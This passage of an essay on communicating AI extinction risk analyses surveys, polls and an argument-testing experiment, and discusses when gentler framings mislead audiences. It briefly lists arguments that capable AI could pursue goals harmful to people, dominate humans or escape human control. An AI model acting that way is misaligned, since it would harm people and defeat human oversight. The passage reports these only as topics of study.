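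Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and 89 could be matched across both. They answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which exaggerates the change.

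People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Average confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%.

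The attendees were not a sample of the public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their mean estimate was already about 50% before it began. The newcomers' result rests on nine of 15 people, and the experts' decline on two of ten. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

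There was also no control group. Some people might have given a higher answer the second time because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and his co-author was the moderator, so neither was disinterested. Their paper lists the self-selected audience, the small number of experts and the possible social pressure as limitations, but not the missing control group or their own roles.

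Even a perfect version of this survey would not have tested Soares's main claim. Everyone heard the same blunt talk, so the results can't show whether a gentler one would have moved people less. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a talk about extinction or one about bioweapons, then compare their beliefs and actions. The Harvard results do count against the fear that bluntness generally repels newcomers, at least among those willing to attend.

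### If the estimate really is one per cent

The lowest answer on the Harvard survey was "under 5%", which the form described as "very unlikely or impossible". Someone whose estimate was exactly Nanda's minimum would have had to choose it, and so would someone at 0.01%. If the talk had raised the second person's estimate a hundredfold, to 1%, the survey would have recorded no change.

Soares's advice is easiest to follow for people who share his alarm. But one of the first commenters, who didn't believe the book's title, still agreed with him about embarrassment. Speakers should work out which position they can defend with conviction and state it, for example that AI poses a real existential threat and society should do more about it.

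Someone who puts the risk at 1% might say plainly, "I think AI probably won't kill us, but there's about a one in a hundred chance that it will, and that is too high." They could accurately compare the risk to that of car crashes, but they can't honestly call AI the listener's most likely cause of death, and they shouldn't speak with the urgency of someone who puts the risk at 90%. Soares's complaint about "even if the chance is tiny" doesn't rule out reporting a low estimate, because it is aimed at speakers who believe the danger is substantial, such as someone who believes 15% and mentions only 1%. Nanda avoided this problem by giving his own estimate of 10–20% alongside the minimum.

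A speaker who puts the risk at 1% should also explain where the number comes from. One person may think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but see only a 1% chance that governments will let anyone build it. Another may be sure that someone will build it and think it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The first person would consider the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly true, and the second would consider it false. Soares says that someone whose estimate is low only because they expect humanity to change course should still say that the present course leads to disaster.

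People who give the same number can also want different things done. Soares claimed that hardly anyone who had studied the subject thought the chance was really small. Commenters objected that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at about 1%, and one recalled that Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, had once given roughly that figure. Nanda treated 1% as a reason to act, but for Pope it was a reason for reassurance.

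A speaker who puts the risk at 1% therefore has to name the measures they support. They have an advantage over Soares, who thought it looked suspicious to predict everyone's death and then ask for annual safety reports. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely but far too probable can consistently ask for reports, outside tests and a way to shut models down.

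## What the public already believes, and how far arguments move it

Polls suggest that indifference to the risk of extinction is more common than disbelief in it. A speaker who expects listeners to reject the 1% claim will spend most of the time on evidence, which may not help if they already accept the claim but give it little thought. For these listeners, the speaker should explain why the risk matters now and what anyone can do about it.

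Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made little difference to how voters ranked it as an issue. Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, shows this most clearly. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, though rounding could shift both figures.

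### How many people believe it

The share of people who believe in the danger depends heavily on the question they are asked. YouGov asked about it for Yahoo News in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The research firm Public First asked about it for Politico in mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. Ipsos then ran a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

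| Source and pollster | Americans asked | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| The Pulse of NH (Ipsos), October 2026 | Adults | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| SmarterArticles (YouGov), October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
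| The Blaze (Public First), September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These results are more consistent than they look. In the Public First poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were "very concerned". Across the four polls from 2026, between about a quarter and two-fifths of Americans gave answers that express strong belief or concern. The larger totals also include people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat".

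Only 7% of Americans in the Public First poll saw no risk, and 15% saw a very small one, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. Someone who shares Nanda's minimum estimate would probably choose "very small", so a journalist who reports only the 63% would count that person as a sceptic. If everyone who saw any risk would put it at 1% or more, 78% of Americans already agree with Nanda. But the poll didn't ask for a number, and some of those who said "very small" may have meant one in a million.

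Belief in the risk also crosses party lines. Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Public First poll, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Public First questioned 12,407 people in six Western countries, and IRTAFAX reported that the share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55% to 65%. In Russia, Russian Field and Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in early November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified. About 59% said they were, ranging from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. AI could escape human control without killing anyone, so this result isn't comparable with the figures for extinction.

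People are much less likely to name AI as an extinction risk when the question doesn't mention it. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three things likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar open question, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

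In an earlier YouGov poll that had people choose from a list, 17% picked AI and 38% picked climate change. The climate figure was well below its share in the open question, partly because most people picked only two items, but AI still gained from being on the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. A speaker can help with either problem, but embarrassed listeners need less explanation and more reassurance that other sensible people share their worry.

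### Why belief carries so little weight

Worry about AI has grown but is still mild. Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society. Of these, 19% didn't worry at all, 37% worried only a little, 29% worried a fair amount and about 15% worried more than that. The share who worried little or not at all had fallen to 56%, from 72% in April 2023. Most of the change came before the autumn of 2024. A random adult from 2025 has only a 51% chance of being more worried than one from 2024, where 50% would mean no change.

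Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of 2,444 adults already contained the same puzzle as Jain's. 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot. Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach* that at least 22% should have been worrying a lot. That doesn't quite follow, because some people may not expect to be alive when the extinction happens, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

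Jain thinks this is because a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs describe software engineering and manufacturing as the two industries most exposed to AI, and point out that voters don't oppose banning automation in those two, though they do in most others. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make voters care about AI.

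This may be changing. Gizmodo reported a 2026 poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted that spring, AI entered the top ten for the first time. Harm to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). These are large, society-wide harms, but far less severe than extinction. Jain's 6% predates the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of September 2026, so it may be too low for late 2026.

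People who rank AI low among their priorities still support controls on it in polls. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), the share who think so is 64%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, while Public First found 48% for a pause and 31% against. Support for a pause was similar in other countries, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, if the national figures reported by 72news.ru come from the pause question, as the American figure appears to. A politician could therefore regulate AI without first persuading voters that it is dangerous, but few voters would punish a politician who did nothing.

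### What happened when people read an argument

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested whether short arguments could change people's estimates. The experiment, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, involved about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest.

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the texts were real arguments for AI risk. The other was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

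Before reading anything, participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the largest round, 65% kept the same estimate after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points among those who read the real arguments. If 100 of the 500 participants raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The experiment is only weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all.

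AI Impacts published the ten arguments on its wiki. They differed in how far they raised people's estimates.

| Result | Argument | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | People who gain much more power may choose a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Best | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
| Best | Loss of control through speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices |
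| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for people |
| Middle | Loss of control through inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Poor | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so they may do harm on a large scale |
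| Poor | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off |
| Poor | Large impacts | Anything that changes the world this much brings large risks |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Researchers and forecasters give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability |

The best-performing arguments describe ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing power or events moving too quickly. Nanda's case for AI risk resembles the arguments that ranked in the middle, since he compares humans with gorillas and warns about badly specified goals. His warning about biology is closer to the argument about catastrophic tools. But only about 45 people read each text in the largest round. If a third of them changed their estimates, each argument's rank depends on about 15 people, and a repeat could easily produce a different order.

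The control text, which was about music, shows how noisy the answers were. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of the text on expert opinion, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 on that five-point scale. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. How compelling people find an argument may therefore have little to do with whether it changes their beliefs. This is also a reason for caution about the message test that put extinction last, because participants were asked which messages they found compelling.

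#### When readers also saw counterarguments

In the opening round, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath. The argument about a second species, for example, came with the reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly come to dominate them. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Grace and Young report removing the counterarguments for two other rounds, and estimates rose overall in those rounds.

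Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 21 to seven. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people within one, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might cancel its effect. Until someone tests that, a speaker should assume that a listener who moves up by a point or two could move back down after hearing a competent critic.

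Grace and Young ran what they called a "small and scrappy poll" to satisfy their own curiosity. They had not analysed the data carefully or checked it for errors, and they invited others to do better.

#### A study with much larger effects

Wilson's pilot study seems to show that persuasion is easy. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short readings about AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best, followed by a text about worried experts, but the differences between the readings could be due to chance.

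Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, instead of measuring it before and after, and offered them three degrees of increase but only one of decrease. He also had no control group, so we don't know how many would have reported more concern after reading about something unrelated, such as music. These choices probably explain much of the gap between his 79% and the 20% who raised their estimates for AI Impacts. Soares's Harvard talk raised the average estimate by about six points, but it lasted an hour and the audience had chosen to come.

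### How the answer format changes the estimate

Grace and Young asked some people to type an estimate, some to move a slider, and others to press a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Young thinks this is because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees. A text box has no such labels, so people who think the danger is remote have to come up with a small number themselves.

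The format also affected how often people seemed to change their minds. Slider users moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Grace was more surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, where a move from 10% to 12% counts as a change even though both numbers fall within the same button.

The buttons may also explain the median of 11%. When Grace and Young calculated the average change, they treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which for the 5–25% button is about 11.2% (the square root of 5 × 25). If they recorded the initial estimates in the same way, the median participant may have pressed that button. In that case, the 11% figure would mean only that the typical American chose something between 5% and 25%.

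### Whether people mean the numbers they give

A median of 11% is higher than many specialists would give, and Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% in June 2023. Some people may really believe these numbers. Taken together, people's answers at least put the risk higher over a longer period, as they should. In April 2023, 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years.

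People can believe that extinction is fairly likely and still live normally, because someone who sees no way to reduce a danger has little reason to change their life. Many people name nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction and still go to work each morning. This weakens an objection from a reader of the AI Impacts results, who doubted that the belief was real because the world would look very different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

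Others may make up a number when a survey requires one. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, although 95% of Americans have heard at least a little about it. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, up to a fifth or slightly more choose it on some questions. When a survey requires a percentage, these people give one too. Made-up numbers would explain why the answer format matters so much, and why a third of participants gave a different estimate a few minutes later, with almost as many lowering it as raising it.

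A third group may have a real opinion but express it badly as a percentage. A person who thinks extinction "unlikely but possible" might write 10% or 20% without considering that this is ten or twenty times 1%. Someone with no idea might write 50%. If three people answer 5% and two answer 50%, their mean is 23%, almost the same as in the AI Impacts experiment, though none of them thinks the risk is near 23%.

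Each explanation is probably true of some people, and researchers could find out how many. They could ask the same people again a month later, since a real belief should be more stable than a guess. They could also ask for the probability of an event whose probability is known, such as a large asteroid strike this century. People who overstate every small probability would overstate that one too.

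### Whether "one per cent" could reassure people

Anchoring, the tendency to shift one's own estimate towards a number one has just heard, could work against Nanda's claim. A listener who guesses 11% and then hears a serious person say 1% may decide that things are better than they thought. Moving only a tenth of the way towards the speaker's number would lower their estimate to 10%. "At least 1%" allows for a higher figure, but a hurried listener may remember only the 1%.

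In the AI Impacts experiment, the argument from expert opinion gave 5% as an example of a substantial probability, and the version on the wiki gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. In the same comment, the reader guessed that participants had overstated their own estimates and then moved towards the lower expert figure. This would explain why an appeal to worried experts did worse than a text about music.

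Distrust could also explain why the argument from expert opinion came last. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, about half thought that executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The argument in the experiment cited researchers and forecasters, not executives, but participants may not have drawn that distinction. Expert opinion also did badly when AI Impacts posted its arguments on a forum whose readers know the subject well. One reader objected that AI researchers have a poor record and that their forecasts change with small changes in wording. Only about 45 people read the argument in the experiment's main round, so its last place could also be due to chance.

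The effect of a number should depend on what the listener already believes. In June 2023, 13% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that there was no chance of extinction from AI, and for them 1% would be an increase. It would match the most common answer, which was about 1%, but more than half gave a higher figure, so 1% would be lower than their own estimate. Quoting the median of 10% from the latest survey of AI researchers would probably not change a typical member of the public's estimate.

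Lowering people's estimates of the risk may not be a loss, either. Someone who says 11% and never thinks about it again does nothing to reduce the risk. If that person hears that the chance is about 1%, and that nobody would accept a bridge or an aircraft that dangerous, their estimate might fall while their support for action rises. A speaker can also ask for the listener's estimate first. If the listener says 10%, the speaker no longer needs to argue that the danger exists, and can reply that even a tenth of that would be too high by the standards of other industries.

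To test whether a low number reassures people, researchers could give several thousand adults the same short argument and randomly vary the estimate in it: no number, 1%, "at least 1%", 5% or 30%. They could attribute the number to experts for half the participants and to an ordinary speaker for the rest. If anchoring is the cause, people's estimates should fall after 1% and 5% and rise after 30%, whoever gives the number. If distrust of experts is the cause, estimates should be lower whenever the number comes from experts, even when it is 30%.

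Participants should type their estimates, because answer buttons would suggest particular numbers. Only half should give an estimate before reading, since people who have just written down a number may repeat it to appear consistent. The researchers should also ask everyone to rank AI among other issues, offer them a real petition to sign, and question them again a month later. If estimates have a standard deviation of about 25 points, detecting a three-point difference between two versions would take about 1,100 people per version. That is more than twenty times as many as read each argument in the AI Impacts experiment.

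## When a gentler framing becomes misleading

Suppose a campaigner thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but in public she talks only about jobs because that topic did much better than extinction in the message tests. Her audience may come away with a false idea of what she fears and why she wants their support. How much she is to blame depends on how she softens the message.

### Four kinds of softening

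| What she does | Example | What listeners may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Selects among her true reasons | "AI will cost people their jobs," which is one of her worries | That jobs are her main worry |
| Gives a weaker claim she also believes | "AI could do working people serious harm" | That this is the worst she expects |
| Uses a euphemism | "AI could permanently displace us," meaning that everyone dies | That she is talking about redundancies |
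| Argues from a concern that isn't hers | "I'm here to save your jobs," though she isn't worried about jobs | That she shares their aim |

Nobody has time to give every reason for concern. The campaigner probably isn't misleading anyone by talking about job losses if they would trouble her even with no chance of extinction. But what listeners infer also depends on who she is. They don't expect a trade union official to list every danger of AI, but if she runs an institute for preventing AI catastrophes, they will reasonably assume that she opens with the danger she considers most important.

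Suppose a speaker fears human extinction but warns only of harm to working people. If her fear is correct, so is her warning, because a disaster that kills everyone also harms working people. But the warning can still mislead, because listeners usually expect a speaker to make the strongest relevant claim she believes. Someone who eats a whole cake and admits to eating "some of it" misleads her listeners in the same way, though her statement is true.

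A euphemism is harder for the speaker to notice because she knows what she means by it. Her audience can think she is making a forecast about employment when she means extinction.

A campaigner can honestly appeal to a concern she doesn't share. She can say "If you care about jobs, you should support this" because that doesn't claim the concern is hers. The appeal becomes deceptive when she presents the concern as her own, and she is lying if she also quotes forecasts of job losses that she thinks are wrong.

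### Misleading people with true statements

The campaigner could do most of this without saying anything false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied the use of true statements to mislead, which they call paltering, in *Artful Paltering*. They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive, and from outright falsehoods. The campaigner omits something if she doesn't mention extinction when nobody asks what frightens her most. She is paltering if somebody asks and she answers with a true story about a call centre that replaced its staff.

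In Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers says some of the team's studies suggest that palterers feel less deceptive than liars do. If so, a speaker's clear conscience is poor evidence that she has been candid. The experimental findings call for some caution because Francesca Gino, one of the researchers, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* lists the team's paper in a review of where the data in her joint publications came from, but being listed is not a finding against the paper, and the definition of paltering doesn't depend on the data.

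*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a post by Connor Leahy and Gabe aimed at people who worry about AI, sets a stricter standard. It counts hiding one's beliefs as lying, whatever the intention, if this predictably leads others to believe something false. It describes someone who wants progress towards human-level AI to stop but thinks this is infeasible, and so argues for something milder while avoiding outright lies. Some readers answered that lies of omission are not lies, according to the follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*. Another commenter, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, called the original post "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial".

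*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* records a more mixed reaction from OliviaJ, who had worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture, for about half a year. She agreed that people who withhold their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. But she thought the charges of lying and cowardice were inaccurate, and moving to Washington had made her more sympathetic to people who work with government. She also considered a "portfolio approach", in which some people are more open than others, and asked what the right mix would be. A portfolio lets each speaker say less, but officials who meet only the guarded speakers will get a false picture of the whole group.

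Whether the false belief affects a decision matters more than whether the omission counts as a lie. A listener who wrongly thinks a campaigner cares most about jobs loses little if she only wants him to read an article. He could lose much more if he gives her money or lets her negotiate a law on his behalf.

### The case for sounding less weird

*EA can sound less weird, if we want it to*, a forum post of May 2022, makes the fullest case for softening. It argues that effective altruists are too quick to assume that strange ideas must sound strange. It says that friends, officials and mainstream researchers take weird-sounding claims less seriously, and that such claims make the movement look more like a cult.

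The post suggests introducing AI risk through ordinary cases in which a system follows its instructions in a harmful way, then adding that the result could be as bad as a "paperclip maximizer". This is an imaginary AI that keeps making paperclips until it has destroyed everything else. A speaker could also call pandemics one of the world's highest-priority risks because they might kill hundreds of millions of people, without mentioning extinction. One reader said they had been sceptical about AI until somebody offered an example that didn't sound exaggerated and seemed "really scarily plausible".

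The post warned against the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and later returns to the ambitious one. It advised starting with the modest claim and building up. This changes only the order of the claims, provided the speaker eventually makes the ambitious one. But the post also suggested that general audiences might never need to hear about the extreme case, and leaving it out changes the message they receive.

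Another reader compared this approach to a political party that opens with "we should invest in public services" rather than "you should pay more taxes". The comparison is a good one, partly because it shows the danger that voters will hear about the taxes only after the election and will have a fair complaint.

### Wildeford's allowance of weirdness

The post borrows from an older argument by Peter Wildeford in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, which he published as Peter Hurford in November 2014. He proposed that people have a limited allowance of weirdness. Someone who asks friends to become vegan, support open borders, freeze their bodies after death and give half their income to AI research will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed by asking for only one of these. He reasoned that if one thing about a person seems odd, the rest will too, while an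 otherwise conventional person can make an odd belief seem more normal. Social psychologists call a related concept "idiosyncrasy credits", and Gwern, in *Weirdness Points*, writes of an "idiosyncrasy budget" and links the idea to the economist Robin Hanson.

Wildeford said that he was sceptical and that the evidence was not all that strong. Readers found several problems:

- The allowance isn't fixed. Weirdness has a cost, and a speaker can choose to pay more of it or earn more trust first.
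- Audiences differ. Open borders may sound normal to students, and some influential people listen more closely to someone with unorthodox views.
- Radicals can make moderates look reasonable, as vegans do for vegetarians.
- "Weird" lumps together several judgements. A listener may think the speaker is unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic, and each problem needs a different solution.

Opinion can also shift quickly. Wildeford listed universal basic income among the weird ideas, and within about two years a reader pointed out that it had become much more mainstream.

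Most of Wildeford's advice concerns which subjects to raise, and a speaker can follow it while being completely candid. A speaker who thinks extinction is the most important problem should use the audience's limited tolerance for strange ideas on extinction and stay quiet about cryonics. The campaigner who talks only about jobs preserves that tolerance but never uses it for the issue she cares about most. Wildeford's suggestion to promote more normal policies that are "almost as good" is closer to what she does, but it only helps if the normal policy really is almost as good.

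By 2022 he thought effective altruism had enough credibility to risk being weird. He was unsure whether his post had done more good than harm, and thought people had taken it more seriously than he intended.

### Who joins after a diluted message

*EA can sound less weird* originally claimed that the same mechanisms would prevent both mild and extreme AI disasters. In the comments, Rohin replied, "This is just not true." Someone worried about misbehaving recommendation systems, which choose what people see online, might want companies to keep a simpler system as a backup. Others might campaign against autonomous weapons, or prefer AI that follows a list of rules people can check. Rohin thought most such measures would help slightly but have little effect on the kinds of AI risk that lead to extinction. The author changed the wording after another reader raised the same point.

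The answer to Rohin was that a mild version might be a stepping stone, especially for people who would otherwise have walked away. Suppose a blunt talk recruits 20 people to work on extinction risk. A gentler talk attracts 100, including the same 20, but five of those 20 end up working only on the milder problem. The gentler talk produces more people working on extinction risk only if more than five of the other 80, or one in 16, come to share that concern. Nobody has measured the true rate, though PauseAI's failure to recruit artists opposed to generative AI is a discouraging sign.

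A gentler framing is less of a problem when the aim is to pass a law, because a signature counts the same whatever the signer fears. Rohin thought a vague message was fine for winning public support for a specific regulation, but that it would lead technical researchers to work on the wrong version of the problem. A campaigner can therefore more easily justify using a message about jobs with voters than with a student choosing a research career.

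People can also try to make an argument sound less strange without changing its content. Rohin did this himself but thought that only about 50 people in the world could do it well for AI risk. He lowered his guess to 30 after some people he asked to try did worse than he expected. Technical language is a common trap because it can make an idea sound *less* weird. A listener who hears that a "goal-directed AI system may pursue some goal that we don't want" might think of software that copies human prejudice, but would be unlikely to do so if told about a system that deliberately kills everyone.

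### A surprising claim with no time to support it

One commenter defended a softer framing in a long exchange with Rohin, but held a different position by the end. The commenter imagined a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has a single conversation about AI and years later helps decide strategy at Google DeepMind. If the student heard only that "an AI might kill us all", they would probably picture walking robots and conclude that the speaker reasoned badly. They might be more open to later arguments if they heard instead that AI could be hard to control and that some experts think it could be really dangerous.

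Rohin objected that "really dangerous" could describe a chess robot that breaks a child's finger after mistaking it for a piece. The commenter replied that a short conversation will leave some false impression, and that a vague one is easier to correct than a vivid one. A mathematics teacher can state a theorem before proving it because the class trusts that a proof exists. Newcomers don't have that trust in a stranger who predicts the end of the world, so they may lose interest before they hear the reasons.

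The commenter still changed their mind about telling people to "be less weird". They thought it might make people avoid strange ideas worth communicating, since the easiest way to sound normal is to say nothing of substance. They proposed "be legible" instead, and Rohin was happy with that. Being legible means making claims that the listener can follow and the speaker can support in the time available.

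This is a better rule, and under it the best opening depends on the setting. Soares had about an hour at Harvard to explain and defend his claim, whereas someone speaking on a doorstep may have 30 seconds. The doorstep speaker can say that AI companies are building systems they don't know how to control and, if asked, admit to fearing much worse. That leaves out most of the argument but doesn't mislead the listener.

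Another participant in the discussion had a stricter rule, "Bayesian honesty", which forbids giving people information that one expects to move their beliefs away from the truth. If the campaigner's audience initially sees a 50% chance that she mainly fears extinction, and her talk about jobs lowers this to 20%, she has broken the rule. But the same talk might make the audience more worried about AI in general, which she would consider closer to the truth. A gentle framing can therefore mislead people about the speaker's concerns even if it informs them about the danger. The original poster accepted that persuasion carries this risk, but didn't think it always had to mislead.

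### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Climate scientists faced a related problem decades earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that he and his colleagues were in a "double ethical bind". As scientists they had to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but they also wanted to prevent a disaster. That required public support, and so media coverage, which meant making simple, dramatic statements and offering "scary scenarios". He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

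He described a pressure to exaggerate, but someone who talks about job losses instead of extinction is understating the danger. A campaigner can do both in one speech if she drops every caveat from an unemployment forecast and never mentions extinction, which is what she fears most.

Critics used the interview as proof that Schneider approved of exaggeration. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) recounts how a *Detroit News* editorial printed a selectively cut version. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in a newsletter of the American Physical Society, quoting Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor after publication that the quotation was wrong. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that even Simon's corrected version misrepresented him. He complained that critics almost always left out the phrase "double ethical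 bind" and his closing hope of being both honest and effective. His whole point, he said, had been to object to a media system that allows no time for either the caveats or the full range of threats.

His reply gave the full quotation, with the invented words in brackets to show he hadn't said them. A later document on DeSmog's website includes those words in the quotation as if he had said them, omits the last sentence, and cites the reply as its source.

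Schneider's first remedy was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing does this fairly well, since it will probably land but nobody should board it. His second was to publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. The campaigner could likewise print a leaflet about jobs that directs readers to a page with her views on extinction. Few readers will look, so the leaflet still shouldn't suggest that jobs are her only worry. Schneider also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to separate the odds of an event from the value judgement about what to do.

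### Could the speaker explain the choice?

A speaker can check her framing by imagining that she has to explain it to the audience. *Transparency for improving weird feelings around community* calls this kind of check the "red face test" and applies it to student groups whose introductory dinners move from the least weird ideas to the most. It suggests telling guests about the order and explaining that the organisers think the core ideas are valuable whether or not people accept the rest. The explanation has to be true, but the post says that not everything needs to be explicit.

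The campaigner might say, "I talk about jobs because they matter to both of us. I'm also afraid that AI could kill everyone, and slowing down would help with both." Most audiences would probably accept that. They would be less forgiving of "I wrote 'displace' so that you wouldn't realise I meant 'kill'," or "I don't worry about your jobs, but I knew you did." So selection can pass this test, but the euphemism and the borrowed concern fail. The weaker claim passes if she is willing to give her real estimate when asked. An expert who won't describe how to make a pathogen also passes, because listeners can understand why.

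Schneider openly explained the pressures on his public statements, and his opponents used the explanation against him for years. If the test were whether an explanation loses any trust in practice, he would fail it for being candid. The test must instead be whether listeners who heard the whole explanation and judged it fairly would still trust the speaker. A speaker could cheat by imagining a very forgiving audience, so trying the explanation on a few people outside the movement would be a better check.

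### Would support survive the main reason?

A speaker can also check whether people would still support the proposal if they knew her main reason for it. A worker who backs a temporary slowdown to protect his job may not mind that she backs it to prevent extinction. He is much more likely to object if she has used his fear of unemployment to win his support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which could deprive him of new medicines and last long after he retires.

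Speaking candidly about extinction may lose less public support for some measures than speakers fear. The Engagious focus groups supported controls on AI even after hearing about catastrophic risks, and few Americans rule out extinction. Neither result shows how people react when they discover that someone has hidden a motive from them. That discovery may do the most damage to trust, as Soares warned about substitute dangers.

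It is hard to tell whether a gentler framing has misled a listener who would withdraw support for a bad reason. A mother might support compulsory safety tests for chatbots to protect her son, then learn that the campaign's organiser mainly fears extinction, decide he is a crank and leave. The tests would protect her son as well as before, so her departure doesn't show that he misled her about the proposal.

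But she may have a good reason to care about his motive. When legislators start to bargain, an organiser who fears extinction might give up checks on how chatbots talk to children in order to keep tests for dangerous abilities. He could reasonably leave his larger fear for a later conversation if he were only offering her an argument she could judge for herself, but he should tell her about it before she agrees to let him represent her in those negotiations.
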